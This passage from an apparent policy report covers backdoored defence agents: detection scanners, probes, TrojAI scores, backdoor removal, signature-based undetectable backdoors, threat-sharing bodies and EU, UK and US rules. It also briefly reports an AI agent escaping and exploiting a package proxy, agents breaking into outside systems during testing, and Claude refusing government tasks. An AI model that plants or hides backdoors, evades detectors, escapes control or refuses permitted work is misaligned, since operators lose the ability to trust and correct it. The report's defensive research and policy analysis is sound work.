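$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[w_1 L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + w_2 L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + w_3 L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\right]$$

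The weights *w* set the importance of three signs that a candidate text is a trigger. The attention term is low when the model largely ignores the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model's possible answers become less varied, and the divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

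Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence. It identified 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same calculation as before, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when they saw the trigger. When it failed, it either did not isolate the trigger from the other text or did not rank it among the best 10 candidates.

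The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches. They also focused on fixed phrases, whereas a trigger can be a topic or a combination of circumstances.

Another team's results suggest that such triggers are much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied the scanner's sampling idea to a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the hidden behaviour, also tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

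The electricity company could run the scanner on its copy of the base model, but it would have to adapt the last step. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured two kinds of bad behaviour, fixed sentences and insecure code. A scanner for a defence agent would need to detect a missed attack or the isolation of a healthy machine. The method also requires the model's files, so the company couldn't use it on a model that runs only on the vendor's servers.

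### Results for small trained agents

Small agents produce actions instead of text, so they can't reveal their training examples in the same way. The most relevant results for them come from TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

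Detectors that reconstruct triggers scored 1.00 in two rounds with reinforcement-learning agents, which had to cross a simulated grid without stepping into lava. In one of these rounds, the trigger was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares that could occur naturally on the grid. That makes it more like a trigger made of ordinary network events than an impossible input would be. But in a round called cyber-network-c2, the best listed detector of this kind scored only 0.71.

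These scores don't transfer easily to a new agent. Reese and colleagues found that a detector built for one type of AI often fails on another, and adapting it took considerable work. Teams in the programme also had sample models for developing their detectors, while a buyer may have only one suspicious agent. The electricity company could make its own samples if the agent is small. A million training steps take about 70 minutes, so training 100 agents for that long, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, would take about five days on one computer. The detector would then recognise backdoors like those the company had planted, but not necessarily others.

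Even a detector's good results depend on which models it is tested on. BAIT achieved a perfect score in a TrojAI round on language models, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on their own models, its detection rate ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the model family. Attackers can also adapt. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that avoided detection and was designed to make triggers harder for one common type of search to find.

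### Inspecting internal activity and weights

Other methods examine a model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple classifiers, called probes, classified this activity in backdoored language models. The probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, that a model was about to misbehave, and some worked without training on examples of the trigger. All of these models came from controlled experiments. The signals might differ in another model family, or in a model that an attacker had trained to deceive a known probe.

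A probe gives a warning only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring the running agent than for testing it at delivery. But it could catch attacks that no tester thought of.

A defender who can detect a trigger from a model's internal features may still not know how to switch off the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that changed from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response. Removing certain other features did suppress the language change.

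False alarms can make a detector useless even if it catches every attack. Boisvert and colleagues tested a method called Watch the Weights, which looks for activity linked to the changes that further training made to a model. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and every harmless website task, because the data used to define normal activity differed from the agent's work. A buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate on tasks like its own.

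### Cleaning a backdoored agent

If the company finds a backdoor, the supplier may offer to remove it by further training. TrojAI measures the result with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *A* is the attack's success rate and *C* is the model's accuracy on normal tasks. A score of 1 means cleaning removed the backdoor without reducing accuracy. The reinforcement learning that Boisvert and colleagues tried hardly weakened the backdoor and scores about 0.001.

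Cleaning works better when the defender knows the trigger. One TrojAI team used reconstructed triggers to reduce an attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8% in language-processing models. In an image-recognition round, a method trained on examples of known backdoors scored at least 0.94, while removing some of the network's connections scored 0.52.

Researchers are also developing ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues add known backdoors to a compromised model. They report that the unknown backdoor then clusters with the known ones inside the model, and that further training can remove them together. The 2026 review of threats to agent systems cites another specialised training method that improved backdoor removal in the models its developers tested.

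The company will struggle to confirm that any of these methods has worked on a particular agent. It can't calculate *A* without knowing the trigger, and even if it finds one trigger, the agent may have another. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which one form of safety training made backdoors harder to detect. The company should therefore insist on a newly trained replacement.

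### Backdoors that testing can't find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results about this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), both for the case where a malicious supplier trains a customer's classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories).

The first result applies to testers who can give the model inputs and see its answers, but can't look inside. The supplier adds a hidden check that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature. Under the standard assumption that nobody can do this with a practical amount of computing power, a tester can't find even one input for which the backdoored model gives a different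 answer from the original.

The second result is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the tester can examine all the weights and training data. The supplier follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers that the procedure uses. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and it covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with random ReLU units.

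The theorems show only that a determined supplier can build an undetectable backdoor under certain conditions, and the second doesn't cover large language models or agents trained by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues cite this work when they describe backdoors as nearly undetectable before activation, but the detection rates above show that many backdoors can be detected.

The first result matters most if the agent's base model runs only on the vendor's servers. No number of questions could then rule out a backdoor of this kind, so the company would have to rely on evidence about how the vendor trained the model. An agent that reads text logs has ample room in its input for a signature, but a single observation of 62 yes-or-no values is too small for a common type that is 512 bits long. For a small agent, the company can also choose the random seed itself and repeat the training,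 which would remove the supplier's control over the random numbers.

### Accepting or refusing delivery

A buyer should ask for the following evidence before accepting a defence agent or a major component:

- an AI bill of materials and a list of the organisations that could change the agent
- signed provenance records for all software, and a signature covering the complete set of model files, with the public keys sent separately
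- weights in a format that can't run code
- the versions of the data, simulator, opponents and reward code used in training, together with the random seed
- test results from a firm that the supplier doesn't control, including the failures, the number of independent trials and the situations they covered
- results from at least one backdoor detector, with its detection and false-alarm rates on similar agents
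- tests with impossible inputs and with real attack logs, including any requests that the base model refused
- a description of who can approve updates and how the agent rejects false or outdated ones
- a contractual duty to report breaches promptly and to supply a newly trained agent if someone has tampered with the old one.

The buyer should refuse delivery if:

- a hash or signature is missing or doesn't match, and the supplier can't send a correct copy through a separate route
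- installation requires code that nobody is allowed to inspect
- the supplier can't identify the source of the base model or the training data
- an unexplained input reliably makes the agent ignore an attack or isolate healthy machines
- the supplier has found a backdoor and offers only to clean the existing agent
- the supplier has had a breach and can't compare the delivered files with copies from before it
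- the supplier can install updates without the buyer's approval
- the supplier prohibits independent testing.

No supplier can honestly guarantee that an agent has no backdoor, so the electricity company should not refuse an agent for lacking that guarantee alone. Before accepting one, it should have more evidence than a clean result from a backdoor detector. If the other evidence is good, the company could accept the agent but require staff approval for its most disruptive actions.

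## Sharing threat information and good practice

A developer that rejects a poisoned component protects only itself. Other developers may already have used the same component to train agents, and they won't know to look for it unless someone tells them. Sharing information about threats and good practice is the least restrictive of the three responses that Lohn and colleagues suggested, because it doesn't prohibit anything.

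Companies share threat reports and security guidance. A threat report describes a particular attack, for example by giving the internet address it came from or the hash of a malicious file. Attackers can easily change both, so most reports lose much of their value within days. Guidance explains how to build or run a system securely, and remains useful until the technology changes.

A report of a poisoned component can stay useful for longer than most threat reports, because agents trained on the component keep their backdoor. The attacker can upload a slightly altered copy within minutes, and the old hash won't match it, but owners could still use that hash a year later to identify agents trained on the original file.

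### One report from discovery to repair

Suppose the electricity company trains its agent partly on a public dataset of network attacks. The second agent, which the company keeps for comparison, repeatedly makes different decisions about one file server. Staff trace the difference to 300 records in version 2.3 of the dataset. All contain the same unusual series of connections and give "do nothing" as the correct response.

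The company's report should let other users find the file, test their agents and decide how urgently to act, without exposing the company's own network.

| What the report includes | How recipients use it | What the company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's name, version, source and hash | To search their bills of materials and training logs | The other components of its agent |
| The pattern that the poisoned records have in common | To find altered copies with a different hash | Its own incident records and any personal data |
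| The effect on the agent | To judge the danger | Which of its machines the agent left undefended |
| The trigger and a way to test for it | To check agents they have already trained | The trigger itself, in any public version |
| The evidence and how certain staff are | To decide whether to act before they can confirm it | Network maps and full logs |

The trigger is the hardest item to handle. Other users need it to test their agents and filter it out of the input, but anyone else who learns it could use it to disable an agent that still has the backdoor. Keeping it secret does not protect against the original attacker, who already knows it. The company could publish the hash immediately and give the trigger only to organisations that confirm they have used the dataset.

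Each stage can cause delay. Staff first have to confirm that the records are harmful, perhaps by training one agent with them and another without. That may take hours for a small agent, but much longer for one built on a language model. Lawyers then check the report for personal data and anything a customer contract protects. A sharing centre may want to verify the finding before it removes the company's name and warns its members and the dataset's maintainers.

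The longest delay may come after the warning arrives. A developer that has recorded the hash of every training file can search for the flagged file in minutes. Without those records, it may have to ask each supplier, and may never discover that a vendor trained its base model on the dataset. Any developer that finds the file then has to reduce the agent's authority and train a replacement.

Government involvement can add another delay if officials have classified part of the information. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes long-standing barriers to sharing. CISA planned to make it easier to declassify and distribute the harmless parts of reports held in classified systems. It also improved its automated sharing tool to address problems with data quality and timeliness.

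In the July 2026 Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the relevant information. An established channel for sharing it might have helped OpenAI connect its escaped agent with the breach sooner.

### Organisations that pass information on

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects reports from its members, removes identifying details and distributes warnings. Lohn and colleagues cite the working groups of ND-ISAC, the centre for the US defence industry. North American electricity companies have their own, E-ISAC. These centres suit threats that concentrate on one industry, but a public dataset may have users in banking, defence and energy, so a warning that stays within one centre would not reach many of them.

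President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for three US federal bodies to establish an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing intelligence on AI security threats, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a senior CISA official described the work as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for building on existing centres instead. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, has an institutional interest in that position, but a new centre would also give security teams another source of warnings to monitor.

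The government moved faster with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, and participation is voluntary. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an analysis for companies deciding whether to join, describes how Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Gold Eagle then discloses each flaw through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University and helps get fixes to software vendors and operators. The participants include developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

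Gold Eagle would be a natural place to report a flaw like the one OpenAI's agent exploited in the package proxy, because the vendor could issue a fix. It is less suited to a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when an AI agent misbehaves, there may be no patch to issue and no recognisable signature to publish.

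The initiative he was discussing, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is meant to fill this gap. More than 120 technology organisations published the plan on 4 August 2026. SAFE would let companies report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and would notify any organisation affected. Reviews would cover the whole system, including its suppliers, and no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules, which would stay useful for longer than the reports themselves. The plan was still a draft in August, and its backers had invited others to help write the rules.

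The Frontier Model Forum serves a much smaller group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its members have agreed to share information about threats to the most advanced models. This could help the developer of a defence agent built on a member's model, but the developer would normally have to wait for that member to pass on a warning.

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The catalogue gives each technique a standard name, so companies can tell whether they are reporting the same kind of attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) recommends using ATLAS to plan defences, but the centre and its partners warn that ATLAS and similar lists concentrate on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks that affect only agents.

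### Legal protection in the United States

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share threat information under its rules, and exempts that information from disclosure laws. Without these protections, a company that reports a poisoned dataset might worry that the dataset's publisher could sue, a regulator could treat an exchange between competitors as collusion, or a journalist could obtain the report through a public-records request. To qualify, companies have to remove personal information that isn't relevant to the threat.

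The Act protects the company from liability for sharing information, but not for the underlying failure. Customers could still sue over a power cut if the company's agent ignored the attack that caused it.

It is also unclear how well the Act covers AI. The hash of a hostile file fits the Act's description of a threat indicator fairly easily, but an agent's hidden tendency to ignore attacks may not. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports on a November 2026 GAO study, which found that the Act's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. Experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools.

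The Act's future is also uncertain. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and its protections have since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. A temporary funding law then extended them (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026), and they now end on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again.

The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate hasn't agreed. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a free speech provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people say, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law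 stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports.

The defence bill was in doubt in early December because of disputes over its cost and the war with Iran, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step towards a single bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

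People who work with the Act disagree about how much a lapse matters. Thirty-five business associations told Congress in November that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Industry groups also say the administration considers Gold Eagle at risk without it. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence, has seen little change in sharing without a long-term renewal.

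Daniel is well placed to notice a decline, but his remark is an impression, and the associations were lobbying for renewal. The two lapses are also a poor test because they were short, and companies may have kept sharing information because they expected Congress to restore the protections. A permanent expiry could have a larger effect. The electricity company can prepare for another lapse by agreeing now with its lawyers on a minimum report, such as a file's name, version and hash, that it would send even without the Act's protection.

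### What the voluntary guidance recommends

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC wrote with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is the guidance most relevant to agents built on language models. Besides the component checks described earlier, it recommends that developers:

- give each agent its own cryptographic identity and the minimum access it needs
- prevent an agent from changing its own privileges or writing to the logs that record its actions
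- require the agent to prove that it is running unmodified code
- keep earlier versions so that staff can return to one that worked properly
- increase the agent's independence in stages, and reduce it after failures.

Other parts of the guidance fit defence agents badly. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person approve high-impact actions, such as system resets, in advance. Restoring a compromised server is a kind of reset, and it is one of a defence agent's main jobs.

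The electricity company could follow the advice on gradual independence by first letting the agent take only easily reversible actions on its own, such as blocking a single outside address. Requiring staff approval for other actions would slow the response when speed matters most, but the delay is worth accepting at first because backdoor tests are unreliable.

In May 2025, the US and its allies published separate guidance, *AI Data Security*, on the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends obtaining data from reliable sources, recording its origin, checking its integrity with hashes and signing authorised changes. It also covers encryption, access control, secure deletion and data drift, in which live data gradually stops resembling the training data.

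The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, also from 2025, has 13 principles covering everything from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should keep track of their data, models and prompts, and publish hashes so that recipients can verify model components. If they use a component with poor documentation or security, they should record their reasons. The European standards body ETSI developed the code into a standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Both are voluntary, but a buyer or a government can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract or a law.

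### The case for keeping it voluntary

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle on 2 June 2026, and the White House launched it six weeks later. By contrast, CISA's rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026. But the AI-ISAC, which is also voluntary, has made slow progress.

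Sharing also costs little and leaves researchers free to publish. Small firms and universities can adopt the guidance they can afford, without paying someone to prove they comply. *The Rise of AI Agents* (Wong and Saade, 2025), a study for the US think tank R Street, recommends voluntary guidelines for each sector as one way to keep agents secure without holding back innovation. The case for voluntary guidelines is stronger for university experiments in a simulator than for an agent that can disconnect a control room.

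The main weakness of information sharing is that the organisation that pays for a report gets little of the benefit. Suppose the electricity company spends $20,000 confirming the poisoning and preparing a report, and 30 other users each save $10,000 by reading it. They save $300,000 in total, but the company saves nothing because it already knows about the poisoning. It has a financial reason to share only if it expects useful reports in return, and other companies may use its warnings without contributing any of their own.

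Lohn and colleagues note that some people regard cyber defence as a public good, since an attack on one system can spread to others. That would justify public funding for sharing centres, and perhaps for confirming reports. The funding might encourage more small developers to take part, though it wouldn't remove their fear of being sued.

There is little public evidence about who shares threat information. The White House declined to identify the companies in Gold Eagle when it launched, according to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The 120 organisations behind SAFE have supported a proposal, which is much easier than disclosing their own failures. In November, a US task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

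Counting reports would not show whether sharing works. GAO describes official estimates of how many threat indicators five federal agencies shared through the automated tool. A thousand addresses that attackers have already abandoned would add more to such a count than one accurate warning about a poisoned dataset. A better measure would be how many users of a harmful component received a warning and how long they took to remove it.

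Publishing voluntary guidance doesn't show whether anyone follows it. A supplier can claim to follow the UK code without letting anyone check, so a buyer who relies on that claim may be no safer. Sharing is least reliable when a developer discovers that its own product is poisoned, because the developer then has the strongest reason to withhold the information its customers most need.

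## Binding security standards

A supplier that ignores a voluntary code loses nothing unless its customers object. Governments can give suppliers a stronger reason to follow it by passing a general law, making security a condition of selling to the state, or excluding suppliers they consider a risk.

| Route | Who has to comply | What they must show | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General law | Every organisation the law describes, such as energy companies or makers of connected products | That their security is adequate or meets listed requirements | Often the organisation itself, then a regulator | Fines, or withdrawal of the product |
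| Condition of sale | Firms that want the government's business, and often their subcontractors | That they have a list of named controls | The firm, an approved assessor or the buyer | Loss of the contract, and damages for false claims |
| Exclusion | A named supplier, and contractors that use its products in government work | Nothing in advance, as the government has to justify its decision | The agency that decides, then the courts | Loss of the customer |

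### Current rules

The next table shows how the main rules, as of early December 2026, apply to the electricity company's agent and to a frontier model (one of the most advanced general models) that its developer sells for defence.

| Rule | Status | Electricity company's agent | Frontier model sold for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general models apply; most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | Probably not high-risk | Covered if the developer also sells the model for civilian use |
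| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; the rest start on 11 December 2027 | Covers a supplier that sells such an agent, but not a company that builds its own | Outside the Act if made exclusively for defence |
| UK network security rules | 2018 regulations in force; replacement Bill still in Parliament | The company has security duties | No specific duties for the developer |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Law since December 2025 | No effect unless the company supplies the Pentagon | Security terms arrive through the contract |
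| California's frontier-model law | In force since January 2026 | No duties for the company | Applies whoever the customer is |
| New York's frontier-model law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No duties for the company | Applies whoever the customer is |

### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, and against inputs designed to mislead the system. High-risk systems include those used as safety components in the supply of electricity.

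That description seems to fit the electricity company's agent. But the Act's recitals, the introductory text that helps courts interpret it, exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. Article 15 therefore probably does not apply to the agent, even though a fault in it could disconnect a control room. It might apply if the company also let the agent reroute power after an attack, because cybersecurity would no longer be the agent's only purpose.

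If the agent did count as high-risk, the company would mostly assess its own compliance. National authorities could check afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

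Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. Developers have to test these models for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and computers that house it. The Act doesn't tie "adequate" to a scale such as RAND's security levels. The European Commission can impose fines as large as those for high-risk systems.

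The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. A developer that sells one model to both banks and a defence ministry keeps its Article 55 duties for that model. If the developer builds a separate agent for the ministry alone, that agent falls outside the Act, so its security depends on what the ministry writes into the contract.

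The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. According to *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026), manufacturers' first duties begin on 11 September 2026. From then, they must report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a product's security, within 24 hours and send more detail within 72 hours. From December 2027, they will also need a software bill of materials, secure default settings and a process for fixing flaws. Breaches of the main requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

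A company that sold a defence agent would probably face a stricter check than the AI Act requires. The Cyber Resilience Act lists intrusion detection and prevention systems among the products that generally need assessment by an outside body. The electricity company would avoid this assessment by building the agent for itself, since it would not be placing a product on the market. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security.

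Most of the Act doesn't apply to open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A university could therefore publish a simulator or a trained agent without an assessment. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and don't face fines. A manufacturer that puts open-source code into its product has to check it and take responsibility for the result. This puts the compliance burden on the firm that earns money from the code, although the volunteers who maintain a library may still receive many requests for evidence.

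### The United Kingdom

Regulations from 2018 already require energy companies and other operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. Operators have 72 hours to report incidents that significantly affect their service, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 72, and would allow fines of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover for serious breaches. It was not yet law in late November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

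The Bill would extend reporting to significant incidents that affect a system's security but haven't yet disrupted the service. The electricity company might then have to report that an intruder had altered the agent's training data, even if the agent had always worked normally.

The Bill would also reach further down the supply chain. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that regulators could designate a supplier as "critical" if an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or society. The company's AI vendor might qualify if many essential services depended on the same model. In August, Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service includes language models and chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

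The UK government at first resisted special rules for AI. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, it called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and argued that singling out AI would give undue priority to one source of risk. It changed course after AI agents broke into outside systems during testing, and tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation will set out the details.

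Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, writes in the opinion article *Cyber security* that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Without an example, it is unclear whether the clause would apply if a backdoor made the electricity company's agent isolate a healthy machine. The company could argue that it had never lost control, because it had authorised the agent to isolate machines. If staff stopped the action in time, Miller's account suggests that any report would be voluntary.

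Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the plans the government had announced a week before the amendment. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she said the plans placed no obligation on AI developers and that incident reporting might apply only to the essential services that are attacked.

### The United States

The defence authorisation act for 2026 relies on the Pentagon's power as a buyer. It requires the department to set a security policy for the AI it uses (section 1512) and a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for it (section 1513). The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. These provisions are closer to what a buyer of defence agents needs than any of the general laws. But they bind the Pentagon first, and suppliers have to comply only once the requirements appear in their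 contracts.

Congress had not finished the 2027 act by late November. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes House and Senate negotiations as still under way, so nobody could yet rely on any AI provisions in either draft.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and alteration. They choose the level of protection themselves, but the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow their own framework. A theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury.

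New York's law is similar to California's but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. These laws don't bind the electricity company, but it can use a vendor's published framework when choosing a base model.

### Excluding a supplier

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and had put its Claude models on classified networks before any of its main competitors did, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

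On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal decision on 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. He found that there was a significant supply-chain risk, that no less intrusive measure could address it, and that the need to act was urgent. The department then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

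The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a second law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached opposite results because the two laws define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
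| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

The California court found that enforcing contractual limits in good faith was not sabotage by an adversary. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports.

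The appeals court interpreted the 2018 Act more broadly. The Act covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after deployment, but the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

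The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on the grounds that Claude might not perform a necessary national security function. Anthropic described the designation as punishment for its views and its refusal to change its terms. A federal appeals court upheld the designation, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

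Seventeen former national security officials supported a rehearing. They argued that the Pentagon decided first and found its reasons afterwards, since the public announcement came four days before the formal decision, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them excluded. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank took the Pentagon's side.

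Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for a forecast. The order stands for now, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

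The rulings don't rest on evidence that anyone had stolen Claude or planted a backdoor in it. The Pentagon's concern about refusals is still valid for defence agents, as Hugging Face's experience with commercial models in July showed. But a buyer can test for refusals before delivery and keep a second model available, which is much less drastic than excluding a company.

Excluding a supplier takes effect faster than a general standard and is useful when a government has good reason to believe that the supplier is hostile. It also creates work for everyone who built on that supplier's technology. A developer whose defence agent used Claude as its base model would have to choose another model, retrain the agent and repeat the backdoor tests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to identify direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology.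 Those uses might include reward code that Claude wrote, which a developer could trace only if it had kept records of how it built the agent.

In August 2026 the UK government proposed a similar power to ban essential services from buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). If a ban covered the agent's base model, the electricity company would need time to replace it, because switching off the agent immediately would also leave the network less protected.

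### Why firms may spend too little

The main economic argument for binding standards is that other people bear part of the loss from an attack. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of an attack, *L* the company's own loss if the attack happens, *E* everyone else's loss, and *C* the safeguard's yearly cost. The company gains from paying for the safeguard when

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

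but society as a whole gains when

$$\Delta p \times (L + E) > C$$

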